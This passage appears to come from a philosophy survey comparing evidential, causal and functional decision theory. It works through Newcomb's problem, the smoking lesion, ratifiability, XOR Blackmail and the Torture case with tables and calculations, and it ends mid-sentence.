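The strong thesis would also rule out credences about matters that the agent is not deliberating about. If Hájek believes that he will choose the same dinner next Tuesday as tonight, he cannot have a credence about next Tuesday's dinner without having one about tonight's. Similarly, the woman who treats her front door the same way every night could have no credence about whether she had locked the door the night before while she was deciding whether to turn the key.

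In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2018) say that these disagreements are largely about terminology. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* traces Joyce's dispute with Levi to whether an intention is a special kind of belief. But Levi also concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually told, is not a proper decision problem, and that is hard to treat as a verbal point. His conclusion would remove the main case that divides EDT from CDT, but it gives causal theorists no advantage. As Hájek points out, a causal agent also needs credences in its acts when they are correlated with the states. In Newcomb's problem, it cannot calculate how likely the million is without those credences.

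### Conditioning on an act that will not happen

Rabinowicz suggests that an evidential agent might not need probabilities for its acts, because it could treat Pr(S | A) as basic instead of calculating it by division. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident of the million given that it takes one box, and have no view about how likely it is to take one box.

The difficulty is that conditional probabilities running in both directions fix the unconditional ones. Suppose that the agent is 99 per cent confident of the million if it takes one box and 1 per cent confident if it takes both. Suppose that it is also 99 per cent confident of taking one box if the million is there and 1 per cent confident if it isn't. Let x be the probability that it takes one box and y the probability of the million. Then

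x = 0.99y + 0.01 × (1 − y)

y = 0.99x + 0.01 × (1 − x)

and the only solution is x = y = 0.5. To avoid having a probability for its act, the agent must therefore have no settled view about how often the predictor's forecasts of each kind come true. EDT doesn't need that information, but an agent who knows the predictor's record might well have it.

A different problem arises when an evidential agent is already certain of its choice. If it is sure that it will take both boxes, the probability of taking one box is 0, and so is the probability of taking one box and finding the million. Pr(million | one box) is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The agent can value taking both boxes at $11,000, but it cannot calculate a value for taking one box. A causal agent avoids the problem here because it uses the unconditional probability of the million for both acts, and the act and the forecast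 together determine the payoff.

The agent could keep a small doubt about what it will do. If it gives taking one box a probability of 0.001, and taking one box and finding the million a probability of 0.00099, then the probability of the million given one box is the ratio of the two, 0.99. This ratio can stay the same however small the doubt becomes. But this assumes that the predictor would probably have foreseen the agent taking one box. Suppose the agent thinks instead that it could take one box only if its hand slipped, and that the predictor cannot foresee slips. The predictor would then almost certainly have forecast two boxes even if the agent took one, so the probability of the million given one box is about 0.01. Taking one box has an expected value of about $10,000 and taking both about $11,000, so EDT recommends taking both. EDT's advice to an agent who is nearly certain of its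 choice therefore depends on how the agent thinks the unlikely alternative would happen.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Medical versions of Newcomb's problem replace the predictor with a physical condition of the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking, while EDT seems to recommend abstaining, which critics count against EDT.

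According to the tickle defence, an agent who knows its own motives learns nothing further from its act, so EDT and CDT agree. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, which the agent can notice before it decides. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. Of these, 180 have the urge, as do 80 of the 800 people without the lesion. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80 per cent of people with the urge smoke, as do 10 per cent of people without the urge.

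| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the urge | 208 | 144 (69.2%) | 52 | 36 (69.2%) |
| People without the urge | 74 | 2 (2.7%) | 666 | 18 (2.7%) |
| Everyone | 282 | 146 (51.8%) | 718 | 54 (7.5%) |

Suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, that cancer is worth −100, and that smoking is worth an extra 10. If an evidential agent knows only the figures for everyone, it values smoking at 10 − 51.8 = −41.8 and abstaining at −7.5, so it abstains. If it knows that it has the urge, it uses the top row and values smoking at 10 − 69.2 = −59.2 and abstaining at −69.2, so it smokes. Noticing the urge raised the probability of the lesion from 20 to 69.2 per cent, and smoking does not raise it any further.

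Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument. Let C be the common cause, A the act, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If C influences A only through T, then

Pr(A | T and C) = Pr(A | T and not C).

Independence works in both directions, so it follows that

Pr(C | T and A) = Pr(C | T and not A).

An agent who is certain of T therefore learns nothing about C from its act.

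Ellery Eells developed this argument in the early 1980s for agents who have no telltale feeling. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates an ordinary tickle with an agent whose little finger tickles only when the million is in the box. Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has something just as useful, knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. Some factor in the agent must allow the predictor to forecast its choice. If that factor influences the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, an agent who knows these learns nothing about the forecast from its act, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

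This suits Eells, who wanted EDT to agree with CDT. It suits evidential theorists who favour taking one box less well, because they need the defence to work in the smoking lesion case but not in Newcomb's problem.

### What the agent has to know about itself

In the table, 52 people have the urge and do not smoke. The defence works only if what separates them from the 208 who do smoke is unrelated to the lesion. If the lesion also weakens willpower, then among people with the urge, perhaps 90 per cent of those with the lesion smoke but only 50 per cent of the others do. In that case, 162 of the 202 smokers with the urge have the lesion (about 80 per cent), compared with 18 of the 58 non-smokers (about 31 per cent). Smoking is now worth about −70 and abstaining about −31, so EDT recommends abstaining even though the agent knows it has the urge.

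Eells excluded such cases by assuming that the common cause works only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make the act rational, and that the agent believes this. But if an agent's beliefs, desires and decision rule settle what it will do, an agent who knows all three can work out its act. It then gives the alternative a probability of zero, so conditioning on the alternative is undefined. The defence therefore needs an agent who fully knows its beliefs and desires but is not yet certain what they will lead it to do.

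Huttegger complains that Eells left it unclear where this self-knowledge comes from, and whether the agent has it at the start or acquires it by deliberating. He builds on Skyrms's model of deliberation but drops one of its main assumptions. In his version, EDT and CDT conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. Khan argues that this reconciliation does not extend to Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation leads to the same choice however the tickle operates, but in Death in Damascus the choice depends on how it operates.

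People also make mistakes about their own motives. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that an agent's credences, utilities and available acts are not "luminous", Timothy Williamson's term for a condition that an agent can know about whenever it obtains. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a credence is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358, and someone who thinks they would rather lose weight than eat another cookie may be surprised to find themselves eating one.

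In their version of the smoking case, someone offers Susan a Camel cigarette. She knows she would rather smoke than not, but she isn't sure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is confident that people who prefer one of the two brands are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer. In fact she prefers Camels, and by her own credences Camels are the brand associated with the condition, although she is unsure about this too. Accepting the cigarette would be evidence that she prefers Camels, so EDT recommends refusing it. The tickle defence doesn't change this recommendation, because she doesn't know the preference that would screen off her act from the condition.

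Isaacs and Levinstein propose a "self-confident" version of EDT. It evaluates acts using the agent's credences conditional on its actual decision situation, which consists of its credences, its utilities and the acts available to it. In Susan's case, it takes as given that she prefers Camels. Accepting one then gives her no further evidence about her preference, and smoking has the higher value. She can work out that she should smoke without discovering which brand she prefers, because the same reasoning applies either way.

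This proposal gives the tickle defence's verdict even to an agent who lacks the self-knowledge that the defence requires. However, a self-confident agent can act on facts that it doesn't know. To win a nickel, it would bet its life that its decision situation is exactly what it is, even if it expected to lose. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories also base their advice on credences that the agent may be unable to identify. Their proposal also doesn't solve the whole of the original problem, because smoking would still be evidence of the lesion if the lesion weakened willpower without changing the agent's credences, utilities or available acts.

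### Predictors who track the act

The tickle defence is most plausible when the predictor's only evidence is the agent's motives. If the agent knows these motives, the million is equally likely whichever act it chooses, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Suppose instead that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time even among agents with exactly the same motives. She might simulate the last steps of their deliberation or foresee how they will break a tie. Within this group, the million is there for 99 per cent of those who take one box and 1 per cent of those who take both. An agent that knows its own motives therefore still calculates that one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. Levinstein and Soares's Death is such a predictor because he can foresee how the agent's mental coin will land.

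An evidential theorist can therefore recommend both smoking and taking one box, by arguing that the lesion influences the act through an urge while the predictor tracks the act itself. A critic can respond with a lesion that correlates with the act just as directly. The evidential theorist must then accept that the agent should abstain from smoking, or argue that someone whose lesion bypasses their beliefs and desires is not really making a choice. The second answer is close to Huttegger's view that evidential and causal decision theory conflict only when an agent doubts that it is fully effective.

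### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey revised his evidential theory in the early 1980s. He argued that an agent acts on the credences and desires it has at the end of deliberation, so it should evaluate its options as it expects to see them once it has decided. He therefore required an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best after the agent has decided on it.

To state this more exactly, let d(A) be the final decision to do A, and let V(B | d(A)) be the expected utility of performing B given that the agent decided on A. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

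V(A | d(A)) ≥ V(B | d(A)).

The definition separates deciding on an act from performing it. An agent might decide to take one box and then take both because its hand slips. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is 99 per cent accurate about the agent's decision but cannot foresee a slip.

| | Performs one box | Performs both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
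| Decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether the agent has decided to take one box or both, so only taking both is ratifiable. Jeffrey's requirement therefore leads an evidential agent to the causal verdict without using the notion of cause. It can do the same for the smoking lesion. If the decision to smoke already provides all the evidence about the lesion, then actually smoking adds none, and an agent who enjoys smoking might as well smoke.

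This argument depends on what the predictor forecasts. If she can foresee slips, in which the agent decides on one act and performs the other, as well as decisions, then taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000 whatever the agent decided, so taking one box is the only ratifiable act. The agent must also give some probability to slipping. If it is certain that it will carry out whatever it decides, the values for slips in the table are undefined.

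The standard objection is that some problems have no ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus, for example, deciding to go to either city makes the other look better. The agent must end up in one of them, so a rule that rejects both gives it no guidance. Khan reports that Gibbard and Harper accepted this instability as the right answer for CDT.

Defenders of ratifiability can reply by adding mixed acts, in which the agent lets a chance device choose for it. Suppose that Death can foresee the probabilities the agent will use but not the result, and that he chooses his own city at random with the same probabilities. With the $1 fare, suppose the agent decides to use a device that has it stay in Damascus with probability 0.5005. Given that decision, staying, fleeing and using the device are each worth $499.50. No option is better than the mixed act, so it is ratifiable. The agent has no reason to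 change its mind after seeing the result, because the result is not evidence about where Death went.

If Death can foresee the result, as he can in Levinstein and Soares's version, the agent will meet him wherever the device sends it. As soon as the agent sees the result, it will prefer the other city. Before that, an evidential agent values the device at about −$0.50, because it will die either way and will pay the fare about half the time. Staying in Damascus is worth $0, so the agent prefers that to using the device, although staying is not ratifiable. The reply also requires the agent to have a chance device. In the models Skyrms and Huttegger use, the agent can choose only between the ordinary acts, and Khan notes that it remains undecided if its deliberation ends before it is certain of one.

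## Does evidential decision theory pay for good news?

Eells and Jeffrey each wanted a form of EDT that would not recommend an act merely because it is a good sign. They were trying to escape Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT has agents manage the news about matters they cannot control. Lewis added that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", a phrase that gave Isaacs and Levinstein their title. The proverbial ostrich buries its head in the sand when danger comes, so it sees nothing alarming but is no safer.

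Gallow says more exactly that an agent manages the news if it favours acts that bring good news about the world even when those acts make the world worse than the alternatives would. To prove that EDT does this, a critic needs an act that causes some loss and no improvement, and that EDT recommends only because of what it indicates.

### Which ostrich?

Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, replies by distinguishing several senses in which a theory might side with the ostrich by recommending that someone avoid bad news. Some of these senses apply to every standard theory. For example, hearing an untreatable diagnosis might cause someone months of dread. That person may do better not to ask, even according to CDT, because the dread is an effect of hearing the diagnosis.

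In other senses, even EDT is not ostrich-like. Ahmed prefers to call a theory ostrich-like if it recommends manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes one think everything is fantastic, and EDT does not recommend this. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to fix, and someone offers it a $10 pill that would make it certain the house is sound. If it declines, its expected loss is $10,000. People with termites are as likely as anyone else to take the pill, so if the agent takes it, the chance of termites is still 1 per cent and the expected loss is $10,010.

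The certainty the agent would have after taking the pill doesn't enter this sum. EDT uses the agent's probabilities at the time of the choice, and the agent's utilities depend on whether there are termites, not on what it will later believe about them. An act counts as good news only if the agent now regards it as evidence of a better outcome, and taking the pill isn't evidence about termites.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed about the pill and decline to argue over how to define the word. They object instead that EDT has agents pay for acts that are evidence of something good but do nothing to cause it.

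### Why Newcomb's problem does not settle it

Newcomb's problem does not prove that evidential decision theory pays for good news. Taking one box costs the agent $1,000, and a causal theorist will say that it only indicates that the opaque box is full. But philosophers still disagree about which choice is right, so a critic cannot simply count taking one box as a mistake. Isaacs and Levinstein add that other theories also recommend one box, for reasons that have nothing to do with news.

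Lewis's complaint was about good news on matters the agent can't control. Functional decision theorists deny that the forecast is such a matter, because it depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Causal theorists may reply that this is bad metaphysics, which is a different complaint from Lewis's.

Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published in 2010, is another. Roughly, it tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life, before anyone had predicted anything. At that point, the agent would want to bind itself to take one box, because the predictor would then probably foresee this and put the million in it. The agent later takes one box because the act fits that plan, and it would do so even if it gave no weight to what the act indicates.

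This argument defends the act of taking one box but not EDT, which might recommend that act merely for the sake of good news. Isaacs and Levinstein grant this and conclude that a critic should look for a case where EDT gives more plainly unreasonable advice that the other standard theories reject.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a case that involves no predictor. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and reverse its choice, and if it learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had struck, so EDT values it at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and recommends the $1. Causal and functional agents take the $100, since their choice doesn't affect whether a ray strikes.

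The bad advice here depends on the agent's odd belief about itself. An evidential agent that expects to take the $100 will treat taking the $1 as a sign of a ray, value it at −999, and take the $100. Expecting to take either amount leads the agent to take it. The case therefore shows that EDT can keep an agent in a bad habit, but an agent without the habit is not at risk.

### Paying not to look

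In Optional Newcomb, an evidential agent pays to stay ignorant. The predictor has already filled the boxes as in the standard Newcomb problem. Before the agent chooses, the experimenters tell it that they will reveal whether the opaque box contains the million unless it pays them $1. The predictor reliably predicts both whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will then take.

Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent accurate about the final choice and the agent knows it will follow EDT throughout. If the agent learns what the box contains, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent can foresee that it will take both whatever it sees. If it stays ignorant, EDT recommends taking one box, as in the original problem.

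| First choice | What EDT then recommends | Expected payoff at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what the box contains | Both boxes, whatever it contains | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Pay $1 to stay ignorant | One box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1 = $989,999 |

The agent pays, and would pay any fee below $979,000. Philosophers have discussed similar cases since Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, Wells calls his version Viewcomb and uses a predictor who is 90 per cent reliable. His evidential agent expects $101,000 if it looks and $900,000 if it does not, so it will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking.

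A causal agent keeps its dollar because it will take both boxes whether or not it sees the contents. A functional agent doesn't pay either, because it would take one box even if it could see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one advantage of FDT is that it never gives information a negative value.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that paying not to see inside a box is less troubling for EDT than it looks, although it does resemble the ostrich's behavior. The agent foresees that its later self would otherwise make what it now regards as the wrong choice, and it pays a dollar to prevent this. If it could commit itself to taking one box whatever it saw, it would do that and save the fee. Causal agents would also pay to restrain themselves in some cases. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent would eagerly commit itself to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor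 made her forecast, since the commitment would then help cause the box to be full.

A causal theorist objects that an evidential agent pays for the restraint after the forecast, when doing so can no longer affect the money. But the causal theorist objects to taking one box in the original problem for the same reason. A convinced evidential theorist has already rejected that argument, so Optional Newcomb is unlikely to persuade them. It is a stronger objection to EDT for someone choosing between EDT and FDT, because a functional agent gets the million without paying to keep its eyes shut.

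### Good's theorem

Optional Newcomb also conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. As Wells states the theorem, it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the cost is negligible.

In the umbrella example from the beginning, the chance of rain is 0.2 and the walker does best to leave the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of 7. Suppose a perfectly reliable weather forecast is free. The walker will leave the umbrella behind if the forecast is sun, which yields 10, and take it if the forecast is rain, which yields 2. Before hearing the forecast, the walker can therefore expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

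To put this generally, let E stand for each thing the agent might learn, and let max_A mean the value of whichever act is best. The agent compares

deciding now: max_A Σ_S Pr(S) × u(S, A)

looking first: Σ_E Pr(E) × [ max_A Σ_S Pr(S | E) × u(S, A) ]

An agent that looks could ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. The second quantity would then equal the first, because the probabilities Pr(S | E), weighted by Pr(E), average to Pr(S). Choosing the best act for each E cannot lower the total, so looking never has a lower value than not looking.

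The proof assumes that Pr(S) is the same in both lines, meaning that the state is equally probable whether or not the agent looks and whichever act it then chooses. EDT does not satisfy this assumption in Optional Newcomb. Looking is evidence that the agent will take both boxes, which is evidence about the forecast. The probability of the million is therefore 0.01 given that the agent looks and 0.99 given that it pays. The theorem's other assumptions hold. The information is free, the agent learns from it correctly, and the agent follows its own theory afterwards. But as Wells explains, whatever the agent learns will lead it to make a choice that it now hopes not to make.

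A causal agent uses the same probability of the million, p, for both options. Looking first and choosing without looking are each worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The theorem therefore applies to this agent, and the information is worth nothing.

### A letter that comes on one of two conditions

The agent in Optional Newcomb can justify paying as a way to make a better choice later. That justification isn't available in XOR Blackmail, where the only decision is whether to pay. "XOR" stands for "exclusive or", which in logic means that exactly one of two claims is true.

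The original story, in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), is about an artificial agent that plays the stock market. The agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An AI researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal, reads the agent's source code and predicts perfectly how it would respond to a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. The message explains all this and asks for $100 million. An evidential agent that receives it reasons that it will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays.

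Yudkowsky and Soares replace the scandal with termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has an infestation, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor learns whether the rumour is true and predicts what the homeowner would do on receiving a letter that asks for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

(i) the rumour is false, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter;

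(ii) the rumour is true, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter states this rule, and the homeowner knows that the predictor has followed it. If the predictor never errs, there are four possibilities.

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

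Because the letter has come, only the bottom-left and top-right cells remain possible. A homeowner who follows EDT is certain that she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. She values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so she pays, as she would for any demand below $1,000,000.

EDT can recommend paying even when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor is right about 99 per cent of homeowners, whether or not they have termites, and that one house in a hundred has them. Given the letter, the probability of termites is 50 per cent if the homeowner refuses and about 0.01 per cent if she pays, so her expected cost is about $500,000 if she refuses and about $1,100 if she pays. With the other figures unchanged, EDT recommends paying whenever the predictor's accuracy is above roughly 51.3 per cent, a threshold almost as low as the one in Newcomb's problem.

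A causal agent refuses. Let t be its credence that it has termites, now that the letter has come. Paying cannot change t, so

U(pay) = −1,000,000t − 1,000

U(refuse) = −1,000,000t

and refusing is better by $1,000 for any t. A causal agent that knows it will refuse can also infer from the letter that t is 1. It accepts that its house is infested and keeps the $1,000 towards the repairs.

A functional agent also refuses, but it holds different things fixed. It reasons that the output of its decision procedure affects whether the predictor sends the letter, but not whether there are termites, because the infestation does not depend on a model of its reasoning. Levinstein and Soares present this as a dominance argument, in which a payer with termites loses $1,001,000. A summary by MIRI follows the letter's rule more closely. An infallible predictor never sends the letter to a payer with termites,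 so she loses only $1,000,000. Both versions favor refusing, but in MIRI's the two outputs are equally bad if there are termites, and refusing is better by $1,000 if there are not.

Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference by asking an agent that has termites and refused to pay what would have happened if it had paid. A causal agent says that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and it would be $1,000 poorer. This could be true only if an infallible predictor had made a mistake. A functional agent says that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. Neither agent thinks that paying would have got rid of the termites.

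### Payers and refusers before the letter comes

To see what willingness to pay is worth, we can compare 1,000 homeowners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse, before anyone receives a letter. The prior probability of termites is 1 in 100, and the predictor is again infallible. Willingness to pay has no connection with termites at this stage, so about ten houses in each group have them.

| | 1,000 payers | 1,000 refusers |
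|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters that reach houses with termites | 0 | 10 |
| Letters that reach houses without termites | 990 | 0 |
| Cost of termite damage | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Payments to the predictor | $990,000 | $0 |
| Average loss per house | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Both groups have the same number of infestations and lose the same amount to them. Levinstein and Soares observe that paying changes only which houses the letters reach. The payers receive 990 letters, each proving that a house is sound, and pay $1,000 for each one.

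If the prior probability of termites is t, payers lose on average 1,000 × (1 − t) dollars more than refusers, so they do worse unless the infestation was certain from the start. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a payer can expect to lose 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = 100.2 million dollars, and a refuser 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million. The difference arises because the researcher collects $100 million from an evidential agent in the 99.6 per cent of cases in which nothing was wrong.

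An evidential agent would accept this arithmetic if she saw it before the predictor did anything. Deciding to refuse would not yet be evidence of termites, so she would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. An agent who follows ordinary EDT abandons this judgement when the letter arrives, which updateless versions of EDT are meant to prevent.

### Why self-knowledge does not help

The tickle defence needs a common cause that works through the agent's motives, and XOR Blackmail has none. Termites do not make people inclined to pay or to refuse. The predictor writes only to payers without termites and refusers with them, so among people who receive the letter, paying is correlated with not having termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an evidential agent pays even if she knows her own motives perfectly.

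They say the same about ratifiability, on the grounds that she would pay even if she knew she was going to. This is right if the predictor foresees the act itself, including any failure to carry out her decision. But suppose the predictor foresees only the decision. If the homeowner has decided to pay and the letter comes, her house is sound, and she would do better if she slipped and kept the money. If she has decided to refuse, the house is infested, and paying by accident would only add to her losses. Refusing is then the only ratifiable act. Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement can therefore stop EDT from recommending payment when the predictor foresees only her decision, but not when the predictor foresees what she will actually do.

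An evidential agent also refuses if she assigns zero probability to paying, because she then cannot condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this does not help EDT. They cite Joyce's argument that a theory cannot be considered correct if it gives good results only when someone else has worked out the best act and convinced the agent that she will do it.

### With the letter in hand

An evidential theorist can accept every figure in the table and still recommend paying. The homeowner is choosing for herself, not for 1,000 households, and she already has a letter, so she considers only the households that received one. The 990 payers who received a letter all have sound houses and lost $1,000 each. The ten refusers who received one all have termites and lost $1,000,000 each. She would rather be in the first group, and paying is evidence that she is.

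She isn't deceiving herself, either, because after paying she correctly believes that her house is sound. She is therefore not an ostrich on the definition Ahmed prefers. If she manages the news, she does so in Lewis's sense, by paying for good news about something she cannot control.

A critic will answer that this compares sound houses with infested ones. The 990 houses were sound before the predictor wrote any letters, and each of these homeowners would have been $1,000 better off as a refuser, with no termites and no letter. The evidential theorist can reply that the letter rules this possibility out, since nobody holding one is a refuser with a sound house. A causal theorist is badly placed to object, because CDT's own comparison includes such a person whenever t is less than 1.

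The reply is harder to maintain if the homeowner can look for herself. Suppose she can check under the floorboards for free before she answers the letter, and the predictor, who takes this into account, errs only once in a million cases. Once she has looked, paying will tell her nothing new, so she will keep her $1,000 whatever she finds. But someone who receives the letter and is not going to pay almost certainly has termites. EDT therefore recommends that she pay without looking. She violates Good's theorem again, and this time the choice she wants to prevent is simply keeping $1,000 once she knows the state of her house.

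XOR Blackmail also forces the evidential theorist to say which agents we should compare, a question that Newcomb's problem leaves open. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing between the forecast and the choice, so everyone who faces the predictor has the same evidence, and those who take one box do better. In XOR Blackmail, payers do worse than non-payers among all homeowners but far better among those who receive the letter. The evidential theorist has to say that only the second comparison matters, and can defend this by saying that an agent should use all her evidence. A causal theorist agrees that she should use it to estimate the chance of termites, but denies that it gives her a reason to pay.

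Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge, and CDT and FDT agree that the agent should refuse to pay. But the case needs a predictor as exotic as Newcomb's, and the homeowner who pays does not interfere with the signal she receives. They wanted a case that relies only on self-prediction, in which an evidential agent pays to rig the signal.

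## Will an evidential agent pay to rig a signal that it will itself receive?

Isaacs and Levinstein call their case Torture. A criminal organization has kidnapped John and tossed a fair coin in private. His captors will eventually release him unharmed if the coin landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before John learns how it landed, they keep him in a cell for two rounds of the same procedure.

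In each round, a light flashes either green or red. It is green with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads, and red with probability 0.9 if it landed tails. If John sees green, he has nothing to decide. If he sees red, his captors offer to rig the light for $1, so that it is certain to flash red in any later round. Paying in round 2 has no effect, because there is no later round. His captors erase his memory after each round, so when he sees red he cannot tell which round it is or whether he has already paid.

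John is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees a red light. He cares a little about money and much more about avoiding torture. A light has just flashed red, and his captors ask whether he will pay. Isaacs and Levinstein think he obviously shouldn't, but EDT recommends that he pay.

### Why paying is good news for John

Suppose first that John refuses. He is certain that he also refuses every other time he sees red, so the light is never rigged. The red flash is then an ordinary signal with 90 per cent accuracy, and his credence that he faces torture is 0.9.

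Suppose instead that he pays. He then pays every time he sees red, so a red light in round 1 guarantees another in round 2. The sequence red-green cannot occur, and John can rule out green-green because he is looking at a red light. If the sequence is red-red, only the first flash is evidence about the coin, since the second would have been red anyway, and the probability of torture is 0.9. If the sequence is green-red, John had no chance to rig anything in round 1, so neither flash was rigged. The two flashes cancel out, and the probability of torture is 0.5.

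John doesn't know which of these sequences he is in. Unless he is certain it is round 1, his credence in torture is between 0.5 and 0.9, which is lower than if he refuses.

Isaacs and Levinstein leave the exact figure open because philosophers disagree about how likely John should think each round is. One simple way to get a figure is to weight every moment at which a prisoner sees red equally. In an example with 1,000 prisoners who never pay and 1,000 who always do, the coin lands tails for half of each group.

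| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-payers: red flashes after tails | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Non-payers: red flashes after heads | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Non-payers: share of red flashes after tails | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Payers: red flashes after tails | 450 | 495 | 945 |
| Payers: red flashes after heads | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Payers: share of red flashes after tails | 90% | 83.9% | 86.7% |

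Among the payers whose coin landed tails, 450 see red in round 1 and are certain to see it again in round 2. The other 50 see green first, and 45 of them then see red. By the same reasoning, 50 + 45 = 95 of the payers whose coin landed heads see red in round 2. John's credence in torture is therefore about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he refuses. Isaacs and Levinstein give the figure 0.867 only for a variant in which the lights also differ in brightness. The counts in the table are not theirs but follow from the set-up.

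Rigging the light produces 90 extra red flashes, half for prisoners who will be safe and half for prisoners who will be tortured. This makes a red flash weaker evidence of torture, but the same 500 payers face torture either way.

### Where the news comes from

The first column is the same for both groups. If John knew it was round 1, the probability of torture would be 0.9 whether he paid or not. The difference comes entirely from round 2, where the probability is about 0.839 if he pays. A payment in round 1 can rig a light, but it isn't evidence about the coin. If John pays in round 2, he rigs nothing but gets evidence that he would have paid in round 1, which might explain why he is seeing red now. Isaacs and Levinstein say that EDT in effect has him pay now to get evidence that he paid in the past.

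If John could tell from a clock on the cell wall which round he was in, he would therefore keep his money. In round 1 he would see that paying brings no news, so following EDT he would refuse. In round 2 he would know that he reasons this way in round 1, so paying would no longer be a sign that he had paid before. The case works only if John doesn't know which round he is in and is sure of his own consistency.

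The light must also be informative but fallible. If its accuracy is a, paying lowers John's credence in torture by

a × (1 − a) × (2a − 1) / [2 + 2a × (1 − a)].

The reduction is zero when a is 0.5, because the light is then worthless to begin with, and when a is 1, because a perfect light would never flash green and then red. It is largest, at 0.041, when the light's accuracy is about 80 per cent.

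These changes are small, but they grow with the number of rounds. With ten rounds and a light that is 90 per cent accurate, John's credence in torture is still 0.9 if he refuses, but about 0.705 if he pays. As the number of rounds increases, the second figure approaches 0.5, the probability of torture before any light had flashed. This is because almost every payer eventually sees red and keeps seeing it, whichever way the coin landed, so a typical red flash is hardly evidence.

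In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) discuss a time-travel case by Nikk Effingham. A man's future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and warns that a nuclear war will kill everyone. The past cannot change, but the warning might be false. Someone could make the man believe that a war had happened, poison him with polonium and send him back to give the warning. Effingham thinks this would be rational and that causal theorists can agree, but Bourne and Caddick Bourne think causal theorists can reasonably resist his argument.

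In Effingham's story, the agent who deceives the man causes the warning that he has already heard. John's present payment does not cause the red light in front of him, though an earlier payment may have caused it if this is round 2. Someone who accepts Effingham's verdict could therefore still tell John to keep his dollar.

### What John would spend

Isaacs and Levinstein assume only that John cares enough about avoiding torture for the small difference in probability to outweigh the cost. To find out how much is enough, let L be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad for him as torture, and suppose that his utility is linear in dollars.

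If John pays, he should expect to spend more than $1, because paying now is evidence that he also pays in the other round if he sees red there. About 91.7 per cent of the payers' red flashes belong to red-red sequences, which cost $2, and the other 8.3 per cent belong to green-red sequences, which cost $1. The average is about $1.92, so

V(pay) = −0.867L − 1.92

V(refuse) = −0.9L.

Paying is better when 0.033L is greater than 1.92, that is, when L is above about $58. If John would give up $1,000,000 to avoid torture, then under EDT he would pay up to about $17,200 every time he saw red.

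Before any light flashes, the probability of torture is 0.5 whether or not John is a payer. Payers see 1,090 red flashes per 1,000 prisoners, so being a payer costs $1.09 on average. An evidential agent would therefore choose not to be a payer if it could choose in advance, but it would change its mind and pay when it saw a red flash.

A causal agent refuses because the coin is upstream of its act. Let t be its credence in tails once it has seen red. Let c be what it expects to spend in the other round if it refuses now, and d what it expects to spend there if it pays now. Then

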